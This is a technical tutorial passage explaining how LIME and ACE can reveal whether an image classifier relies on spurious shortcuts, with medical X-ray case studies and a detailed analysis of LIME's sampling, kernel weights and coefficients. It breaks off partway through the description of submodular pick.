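# Checking with LIME and ACE whether an image classifier relies on the right features

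## Why a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as wolf or husky, fracture or no fracture. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training. A high score means that the classifier mostly assigns the right class, but it doesn't show which features of the images the classifier used. Sometimes those features have nothing to do with the task, such as snow behind the animal or a tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays.

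LIME and ACE are methods for finding which features a classifier uses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides parts of one image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which groups similar pieces of images from one class into concepts, such as wheels or asphalt, and scores how much the classifier responds to each.

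### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or three per pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones before it. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called that layer's activations. If we treat them as the coordinates of a point, images with similar activations lie close together.

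Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used a standard network, Inception-v3, that shows the scale of this. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and turns it into 2,048 small grids, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears in different parts of the picture. Averaging each grid leaves 2,048 activations $z_1, \dots, z_{2048}$. In an ordinary classifier of this type, the last layer then computes a score for each class $k$:

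$$s_k = w_{k,1} z_1 + \dots + w_{k,2048} z_{2048} + b_k$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b_k$, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. None of the 2,048 numbers has a name like "bone" or "scanner".

Training sets the weights. For each training image, it compares the predicted probabilities with the label that a person supplied and computes a loss, typically $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the labels represent the task in this procedure. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that training does not favour either of two features that reduce the loss equally well. If most wolf photographs contain snow, detecting snow lowers the loss just as detecting muzzles does. The network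 may even rely more on snow than on muzzles, because networks tend to learn features that are easy to fit, such as background textures and watermarks, over more complex relevant ones. Delzer and Bender (2026) call this tendency simplicity bias in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Researchers have found many in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings in photographs of moles and rashes, the make of an MRI scanner, and chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain marks a patient whom someone has already diagnosed. Networks can also predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts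 see no sign of it, and any such hidden signal could become a shortcut.

### Why the test set misses it

Developers commonly shuffle their labelled images and split them at random into a training set and a test set. If the wolves in the collected images happen to have snow behind them, they will have it in both sets.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this problem with at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules score equally well on new images with the same arrangement, so testing on such images can't show which one the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes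 to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position. More data with the same arrangement would not have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large real datasets usually contain such shortcuts too.

The same thing happens with data that nobody rigged. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One of the words it used was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

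Pooling data from several hospitals can make a classifier's score even more misleading. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with different pneumonia rates. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately. Ranking every X-ray only by its hospital system's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

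### Two medical cases

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. About 3% showed a fracture. They trained separate models on Inception-v3 activations from these images to predict fracture and 19 other variables. Five of these described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was a priority. All 20 models beat chance. The model that distinguished the two most common types of scanner reached an AUC of 1.00, while the fracture model reached 0.78.

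They then kept the fracture model fixed and changed the test set. They paired each image that showed a fracture with one that didn't, choosing pairs of patients who were progressively more alike.

| Choice of non-fracture images | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

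The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is indistinguishable from guessing. The model could no longer separate patients with and without fractures once they had the same profile, so its earlier success had come from the profile. A careful team might well have matched patients only on age and sex, and would then have missed this.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the fracture model as one that relied on scanner type. That slightly overstates the result, because the experiment's final step matched on many hospital variables together. The design also favoured shortcuts. The training set had only 572 images with fractures, and the model received only ten numbers per image, which gave the image's position along the directions in which the radiographs' activations varied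 most. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, and they probably held little information about a fine crack in a bone. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching test on the outputs of another team's hip-fracture model, which used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This test was weaker because they had fewer variables to match on, but it suggests that a model can avoid relying on patient and hospital variables.

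The COVID-19 case is more alarming because many teams were using similar data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers as recent publications had. The negative images were 112,120 chest X-rays from one American hospital. The positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources, in cropping, lettering or how patients stood, therefore predicted the label almost perfectly.

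On held-out images from the same sources, the AUC was 0.992. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it was 0.76, about half as far above chance. Training on the Valencia data, where positives and negatives came from one region, did not close the gap. DeGrave and colleagues report an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the American set. They also tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models did no better. Because some patients with a positive laboratory test may have had nothing visible on their X-rays, they also tried counting as positive only the Valencia patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the AUC on outside data rose only to 0.74.

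To find out what the classifiers were using, the researchers computed feature attributions, which score each pixel or region of an image by its influence on the prediction. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, the letter that shows which side of the body is which. The marker's style differed between the sources, so the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. It became less certain about the positive image but still gave it a probability of about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature it used. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive image's score by more, so the marker clearly influenced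 the predictions.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Curation also seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but none of that kind in three collections that medical professionals curated.

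### What an explanation can settle

Anyone checking a classifier has to keep three questions apart:

- What does the classifier respond to?
- Is that feature appropriate for the task?
- Will relying on it cause errors in use?

LIME and ACE provide evidence only about what the classifier responds to. If LIME highlights a patch of snow, someone who knows about wolves has to judge whether snow is a bad reason to answer "wolf". Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that, under their own definition of a spurious signal, deciding that a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

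That decision can be hard, and it can depend on how people use the output. The risk of a hip fracture does depend on the patient's age, and Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system acting entirely on its own may as well use such information. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age will count it twice if, unknown to them, the classifier's score includes it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient data as if the two were independent. They got an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model that received both together. The loss is small, but the example shows that a feature acceptable in one product can be a defect in another.

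In a milder case, ACE ranked players' jerseys as more important than the ball for the class "basketball" in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48. Relying on jerseys seems harmless for sorting sports photographs, but it would be a serious fault in a classifier meant to find balls.

A shortcut leads to errors when the correlation behind it doesn't hold where the classifier is used. The usual check is to test the classifier on data from an outside hospital. This is much better than testing on a random split, but it can miss a shortcut that also works at the outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks kept AUCs of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. If men and women in both places tested positive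 at different rates, a COVID-19 classifier could use sex and still pass the outside test. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that fail on systematically different data, which would exclude a shortcut that passes this test. Defining a shortcut as a rule that lacks a proper connection to the task includes such cases, which matter because the correlation could still fail somewhere else.

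### Local and global explanations, and the access they need

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns a whole class or a whole model. LIME is local and ACE is global, which limits what each result can support. A LIME map of one photograph may show that snow drove that prediction, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' well-known demonstration with huskies and wolves, even if the classifier ignores snow in the next photograph. They state explicitly that features important near one image need not be important overall, and vice versa. ACE can rank jerseys first for basketball, but that ranking doesn't establish why the classifier mislabelled a particular picture. Each run of ACE also covers only one class, so it doesn't explain the whole model.

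The two methods also need different access to the classifier. LIME needs only its outputs. The user submits altered copies of an image and records the probability of the class, or just the yes-or-no decision if the system returns nothing else. ACE also needs the activations of a chosen layer, to judge which image pieces are alike, and gradients, which measure how the class score changes when those activations move slightly in some direction. A hospital that reaches a vendor's classifier only through a web service can therefore run LIME, but it can't run ACE unless the vendor provides access to the activations and gradients.

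### Faithfulness and stability

How much we can trust an explanation depends on its faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the classifier uses. Stability is how similar the explanation stays when someone repeats the procedure or slightly changes its settings.

Repeating an explanation method tests only whether its results are stable. A program that marks the centre of every photograph as the important region would give the same result every time, but that result would contain no information about the classifier. An explanation can also be faithful but unstable. Suppose that two patches of snow raise the "wolf" score by almost the same amount, and that a method reports only the most influential patch. It may report the left patch in one run and the right patch in the next. Both results are faithful as far as they go, because the classifier uses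 both patches.

A map can also be faithful to the classifier without looking sensible. If a map of a chest X-ray fails to highlight the diseased tissue, the map may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the classifier does not use that tissue. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that critics of such maps had confused these two possibilities. To check their own maps, they replaced the 10% of pixels that the map scored highest in each of 100 X-rays with the corresponding pixels of an average COVID-positive image. This changed the classifier's output more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. Beating random pixels is a low bar, but the test compares the map with the classifier's behaviour rather than with someone's idea of where the disease should be.

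## Running LIME on one image

LIME builds its maps from experiments much like the pixel replacements of DeGrave and colleagues. It hides random parts of one image many times and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which parts are visible, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

The running example is a photograph of a husky in the snow, to which a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of "wolf". The user wants to know which parts of the photograph led to this high probability.

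### Hiding parts of the image

The first step is to divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The usual tool, the Python package lime, does this by default with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups pixels around the places where these points are densest (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). On photographs from the ImageNet recognition challenge, Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 superpixels per image on average.

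The number of superpixels depends heavily on the settings. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) cut one photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 or 200 superpixels by changing a single quickshift parameter.

LIME then makes perturbed samples, which are copies of the photograph with some superpixels hidden. If there are $d$ superpixels, a list of $d$ zeros and ones describes each sample. This list is the mask $m = (m_1, \dots, m_d)$, where $m_j = 1$ means that superpixel $j$ stays visible and $m_j = 0$ means that LIME hides it. The package flips a fair coin for every superpixel in every sample. Where the coin hides a superpixel, the package fills the patch with its own mean colour, unless the user has chosen a fixed colour such as black. A pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$ therefore takes the value

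$$x'_u = m_j\, x_u + (1 - m_j)\, \bar{x}_u$$

where $x_u$ is its original value and $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement.

By default, the package makes 1,000 such samples and runs the classifier on each. We write $f(m)$ for the probability of "wolf" that the classifier returns for the sample with mask $m$. The classifier also returns the probabilities of every other class, so the package can explain several classes using the same samples. By default it explains the five most probable. Running the classifier takes up most of the running time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network.

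### Fitting the surrogate model

LIME now has a table of 1,000 masks and 1,000 outputs. It fits a surrogate model to them, which is a linear formula with one coefficient per superpixel:

$$g(m) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_1 + \dots + \beta_d m_d$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much keeping superpixel $j$ raises the predicted probability, and the intercept $\beta_0$ is the prediction when LIME hides every superpixel.

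Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal more generally. The explanation is the surrogate model that minimises the sum of a loss and a complexity penalty:

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the family of permitted surrogate models. They use linear models, but short decision trees would also qualify. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$, because nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of terms. The loss measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's outputs, with more weight on samples that resemble the original image:

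$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi) = \sum_{m} \pi(m)\,\bigl(f(m) - g(m)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(m) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(m)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D(m)$ is the distance between the sample and the original image. The function $\pi$ is called the kernel, and its width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with that distance. A small width makes the fit depend on samples with little of the image hidden, while a very large width gives all samples equal weight.

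In the 2016 paper, the penalty is zero for a surrogate model with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Finding the best $K$ superpixels would take too long, so the paper uses an approximation called K-Lasso. It selects $K$ superpixels with lasso regression, whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then computes the coefficients of the selected superpixels with ordinary least squares.

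The package uses a simpler method, which keeps all the superpixels and fits their coefficients with ridge regression. This adds a penalty of $\lambda(\beta_0^2 + \dots + \beta_d^2)$ to the loss, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, and so shrinks every coefficient a little. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels, the penalty is so small relative to the rest of the loss that an analysis can ignore it.

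### Displaying the result

The package highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. In the husky example, these might be four patches of snow and an ear. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a picture to which Inception gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They made a separate map of ten superpixels for each class. The guitar was acoustic, but the map for "electric guitar" showed that the network had responded to the fretboard, an understandable mistake because both kinds of guitar have one.

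The standard display omits negative coefficients, which mark the regions that lower the probability of the class. It also highlights five superpixels with positive coefficients, however small, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. Someone checking for shortcuts can see the sign and size of every coefficient by printing them or drawing them all as a heat map.

The package has two parameters named `num_features`, which are easy to confuse. In the function that computes the explanation, `num_features` limits how many superpixels enter the surrogate model, so changing it can change the coefficients. In the function that draws the map, it only changes how many superpixels the map highlights.

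### The paper and the package differ

Many descriptions of LIME mix the published algorithm with the package's defaults. The two differ at almost every step.

| Step | 2016 paper | Default in the package |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| What each sample keeps | a random number of superpixels, with every number equally likely | each superpixel with probability 0.5 |
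| Replacement | grey | mean colour of the superpixel |
| Number of samples | no fixed value for images | 1,000 |
| Distance for images | L2 | cosine |
| Kernel width | no fixed value for images | 0.25 |
| Fit | K-Lasso | ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Display | $K$ superpixels (10 for the guitar) | 5 superpixels |

The distance and the width have to be chosen together, because a width that is moderate for one distance can be tiny for another. The L2 (straight-line) distance between a mask and the all-ones mask of the original image is the square root of the number of hidden superpixels. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two masks. For a mask that keeps a share $s$ of the superpixels, it equals $1 - \sqrt{s}$, so it never exceeds 1.

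Tan, Tian and Li (2023) analyse LIME with the L2 distance and a width of 0.25 in *GLIME*. With these settings, a sample that hides half of the $d$ superpixels has a weight of $e^{-8d}$, which is about $10^{-70}$ for 20 superpixels. Even a sample that hides a single superpixel has a weight of only $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. Weights this small make the weighted loss almost zero, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues conclude that small weights make LIME unstable, and show an image on which the surrogate model explains almost none of the variation in the outputs.

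Those results hold for the kernel analysed, but they don't carry over directly to running the package on an image with its default settings. With the cosine distance, which lime's documentation gives as the default for images, a half-hidden sample keeps a weight of about 0.50. A recent survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), instead gives L2 as the distance in LIME's standard implementation. A written record of a LIME check should therefore state both the distance and the width, rather than just "default settings".

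### How local the explanation is

With the package's defaults, the diagram Ribeiro and colleagues use to illustrate "local" is misleading for most photographs. In the diagram, samples close to the original image carry large weights and distant samples carry small ones. A straight line fitted to these points follows the classifier's behaviour near the original.

One reason is that LIME decides whether to hide each superpixel by a coin flip. With 60 superpixels, it hides 30 on average, and about 97% of samples have between 22 and 38 hidden. A sample with a quarter or fewer hidden occurs about once in 15,000 draws, so a run of 1,000 samples will usually contain none. Rashid and colleagues describe the samples as a kind of hypersphere around the original image with almost nothing near the centre.

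The kernel can't make up for this, because it gives nearly equal weights to the samples that do occur. Garreau and Mardaoui give the package's kernel as $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the weights are as follows.

| Share of superpixels hidden | Weight of the sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

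(Rashid and colleagues print the formula without the 2, which would lower the weight of a half-hidden sample to about 0.25.) Nearly all samples have 22 to 38 of the 60 superpixels hidden, and across that range the weight falls from about 0.72 to 0.29. Weighting has little overall effect, moving the average number of hidden superpixels from 30 to about 29.

A default LIME map of the husky describes how the classifier behaves on versions of the photograph with about half the image missing. The explanation is local in that it concerns one photograph, but it doesn't describe the effect of small changes to that photograph, which is what many readers will take "local" to mean.

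How informative these half-hidden pictures are depends on the image and the classifier. In the hyena example, where the original scored 99.46%, the outputs for 50 superpixels varied enough for the fit to identify some superpixels as important. As Rashid and colleagues increased the number of superpixels, the outputs fell into a narrower band, the coefficients became small and nearly equal, and the maps became meaningless. To check for this before looking at any map, a user can follow Rashid and colleagues and divide the width of the range containing the middle 98% of the outputs by the original image's score. A result close to zero means the samples contain hardly any variation to explain.

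They also propose drawing the number of visible superpixels uniformly, as the 2016 paper did, so that some samples are nearly complete. But they then multiply each weight by a correction factor that restores the proportions of the coin flips. With enough samples, their version therefore converges to the same coefficients as ordinary LIME, so it isn't more local, though it may converge more reliably.

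### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. The general formula is long, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid m_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

$\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average output over all masks, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid m_j = 1]$ is the average over the masks that keep superpixel $j$. Half of all masks keep it, so the formula equals the average output with superpixel $j$ visible minus the average with it hidden. The coefficient is thus the average effect of revealing superpixel $j$ when a random half of the other superpixels are visible.

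In game theory, this quantity is the Banzhaf value, which measures a voter's power by how often their support changes the result. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) defines it for image features as the change in output from adding a feature, averaged over every possible set of the other features. A simpler method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, compares the complete image with the image that lacks only feature $j$. LIME approaches leave-one-out when the kernel is extremely narrow, because only the original image and the samples with one hidden superpixel then have noticeable weight.

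The default width of 0.25 is much closer to the wide end. The weights shift the average number of hidden superpixels by only about one in 60, so the simple formula approximates well what the package computes for a typical photograph.

Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their theorem requires is proportional to $d^7 e^{4/\sigma^2}$, and at a width of 0.25 the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, so the theorem does not show that 1,000 samples are enough. Far fewer samples than the theorem requires may well suffice in practice, but two runs with 1,000 samples each can still produce different maps.

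### A worked example with snow

Suppose the classifier ignores the dog and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.2 when it isn't. To keep the arithmetic short, let the photograph have two superpixels, the snow and the dog, and let all samples count equally. There are then four possible masks.

| Snow | Dog | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 |
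| visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| hidden | visible | 0.2 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.2 |

The average over all four masks is 0.55. The average over the two masks that keep the snow is 0.9, so the coefficient of the snow is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.55) = 0.7$. The average over the two masks that keep the dog is 0.55, so its coefficient is 0. This is the right answer, and the map clearly shows that the classifier is using the background.

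Now suppose quickshift cuts the snow into two superpixels, left and right. The probability is still 0.9 with all the snow visible and 0.2 with none. The probability with only one patch visible depends on the classifier. If it needs both patches, one alone leaves the probability at 0.2. If either patch is enough, one alone gives 0.9. If each patch adds half of the effect, one alone gives 0.55.

The left patch gets a coefficient of 0.35 whether the classifier needs both patches, either patch suffices, or each patch adds half. If the classifier needs both, the four combinations of left and right give 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.375. The average with the left patch visible is 0.55, so its coefficient is $2 \times (0.55 - 0.375) = 0.35$. If either patch suffices, the outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.725. The average with the left patch visible is 0.9, so its coefficient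 is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.725) = 0.35$. By symmetry, the right patch gets the same coefficient in each case, and the dog still gets 0.

| How the classifier uses the two patches | Output with one patch | Coefficient of each patch | $R^2$ | Surrogate's prediction for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.725 |
| Either suffices | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.075 |
| Each adds half | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.900 |

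The three maps are identical, but the classifiers behave differently. Cropping out the left patch would correct the first classifier's mistake, leave the second's unchanged, and halve the effect in the third.

The last two columns contain information that the map leaves out. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate model reproduces. It is 1 when the effects of the patches add up and 2/3 in the first two rows, where the patches interact. A low value therefore means that a sum of separate effects describes the classifier poorly, but it doesn't show which kind of interaction is present. The surrogate model's prediction for the complete photograph distinguishes the two kinds. The true output is 0.9, and the surrogate predicts too little when the classifier needs both patches and too much when either suffices. In the second case it predicts 1.075, which is impossible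 for a probability.

The fitting routine in lime returns both numbers along with the coefficients, so checking them requires no extra computation. They are harder to interpret on a real photograph than in this example, because many superpixels interact at once and the two kinds of error can cancel out. A more direct check is to hide one patch of snow at a time and query the classifier again.

That check also shows why leave-one-out would be a poor replacement for LIME here. When either patch of snow is enough for the prediction, hiding one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0 and misses the snow. LIME finds it because many of its samples hide one patch, which reveals the effect of the other. Hiding so much of the image is therefore a real advantage when looking for shortcuts, which often fill large parts of the background.

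### When a feature covers many superpixels

The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of patches grows. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple artificial shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If it extends over $p$ superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when all of them are visible, and with a wide kernel each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. This follows from the formula for the coefficient, which is twice the difference between two probabilities. The probability that all $p$ superpixels are visible is $1/2^{p-1}$ given that superpixel $j$ is visible, and $1/2^p$ without that condition, so twice the difference is $1/2^{p-1}$.

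Running LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples, the default ridge penalty and black as the replacement, gave coefficients close to the predicted values. The halving happens even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel.

Garreau and Mardaoui say that LIME divides the importance evenly among the superpixels that contain the shape. The shares are equal, but their total shrinks once there are more than two such superpixels. The same reasoning gives an $R^2$ of $p/(2^p - 1)$, where $p$ is the number of superpixels that contain the shape.

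| Superpixels covered by the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The figures are the same for a classifier that responds as soon as any one of the $p$ superpixels is visible. If ten patches of snow are each enough for "wolf", almost every sample contains at least one of them, so the output hardly ever changes. Each patch then gets a coefficient of about 0.002 times the full effect, and the snow disappears from the map. A classifier that responds more strongly the more snow it receives would not cause this problem, since each patch would keep its proportional share. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

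Merging the snow into one large superpixel restores the full coefficient, so a LIME run is worth repeating with a coarser segmentation when the first map shows nothing convincing, especially if $R^2$ is low.

Some features don't correspond to any set of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where the tone covers the whole picture. Researchers found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in the COVIDx collection, which also don't correspond to particular superpixels, so a LIME map is unlikely to identify them.

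### Explanations add up when models do

Garreau and Mardaoui also show that LIME's explanations are linear in the classifier's output. If the output is the sum of two functions, its coefficients are the sums of the two functions' coefficients, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the ridge penalty. For example, when a system averages the probabilities from five networks, its LIME coefficients are the averages of the networks' coefficients, provided that all five use the same superpixels and replacement. A shortcut that only one network uses will therefore appear in the combined map at a fifth of its strength.

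The property applies to whichever output the user passes to LIME. The class score in a network like Inception-v3 is a weighted sum of activations, so LIME's explanation of the score is the same weighted sum of its explanations of the activations. This doesn't hold for probabilities, because the step that turns scores into probabilities is not linear. Most users explain probabilities, partly because the package is designed to take them.

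The linear case also gives an exact formula. If the classifier just multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the coefficient of a superpixel is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \text{ in superpixel } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

whatever the width of the kernel. The surrogate model then reproduces the output for the original image exactly. The formula shows that a superpixel gets a large coefficient only if the classifier gives its pixels weight and the replacement differs from the original. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this with another handwritten digit. One superpixel lay in a corner where the classifier's weights were high, but its pixels were already black. Replacing black with black changed nothing, and the coefficient was 0. For the same reason, filling a smooth white patch of snow with its own mean colour may leave the snow in place.

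### The link to integrated gradients

Most classifiers are not linear, but the linear formula can still be used to approximate LIME without random samples. Using the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel of the original image as the linear weights often fails. When a network is very confident in its answer, small changes to the image barely affect the output, so the gradients are close to zero even for pixels that matter.

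Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that avoids this problem. It fades the image $x$ gradually into the replacement image $\bar{x}$, averages the gradient for each pixel along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (x_u - \bar{x}_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\bigl((1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (the replacement). If we use the averaged gradients as the weights $\lambda_u$ in the linear formula, the predicted LIME coefficient of a superpixel is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

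To test the prediction, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per collection. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and averages about 0.05 if one list is five superpixels picked at random from 60.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception-v3. An index of 0.35 means the two lists share two or three of their five superpixels. That is far more than chance would produce, but two users who each saw only one of the maps could still form different impressions. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random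 variation, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that where the chosen superpixels differ, they often lie close together.

The approximation works only if the output changes smoothly with the pixels. The output of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes in jumps, and its gradients are zero between them. Integrated gradients would therefore give every superpixel a score of 0, while LIME could still find the superpixels that affect the output.

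If the user has access to a neural network's gradients, the comparison adds little computation to a LIME run. In these experiments, it took 20 gradient computations, while LIME took 1,000 queries. Strong agreement suggests that the top superpixels are not just due to the random samples. It is weaker evidence that the map is right, because both methods use the same superpixels and the same replacement. If the replacement for a patch of snow still looks like snow, both methods will give that patch a low score even if the classifier relies on snow.

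## From single explanations to a judgement of the whole classifier

Someone approving a classifier needs to know how it behaves on thousands of images, but each LIME map covers only one, and a reviewer usually has time to study a few dozen maps at most. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes most checks with attribution maps as qualitative and image-by-image.

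Several sensible maps are weak evidence that a classifier uses no shortcut. As Delzer and Bender point out, not every image contains the shortcut, and the classifier may well use proper features on those that don't. If the shortcut appears in a share $q$ of a class's images, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen images all lack it is $(1-q)^n$. For a shortcut in 20% of images, a sample of ten contains no example 11% of the time, and 14 images are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. For a shortcut in 2% of images, a sample of ten contains no example 82% of the time, and a 95% chance requires 149 images. Even these figures assume that the person checking the maps recognises the shortcut whenever it appears.

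### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a better way to choose examples than picking them at random. Their method, submodular pick (SP-LIME), first runs LIME on every example in a collection. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the method selects $B$ examples whose explanations together cover the most important features. The researchers developed the method on text, where the features are words.

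The method stores the explanations in a matrix $W$ with one row per document and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of word $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of document $i$, or zero if the explanation doesn't include the word. The importance of a word grows with its total over all documents:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

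$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

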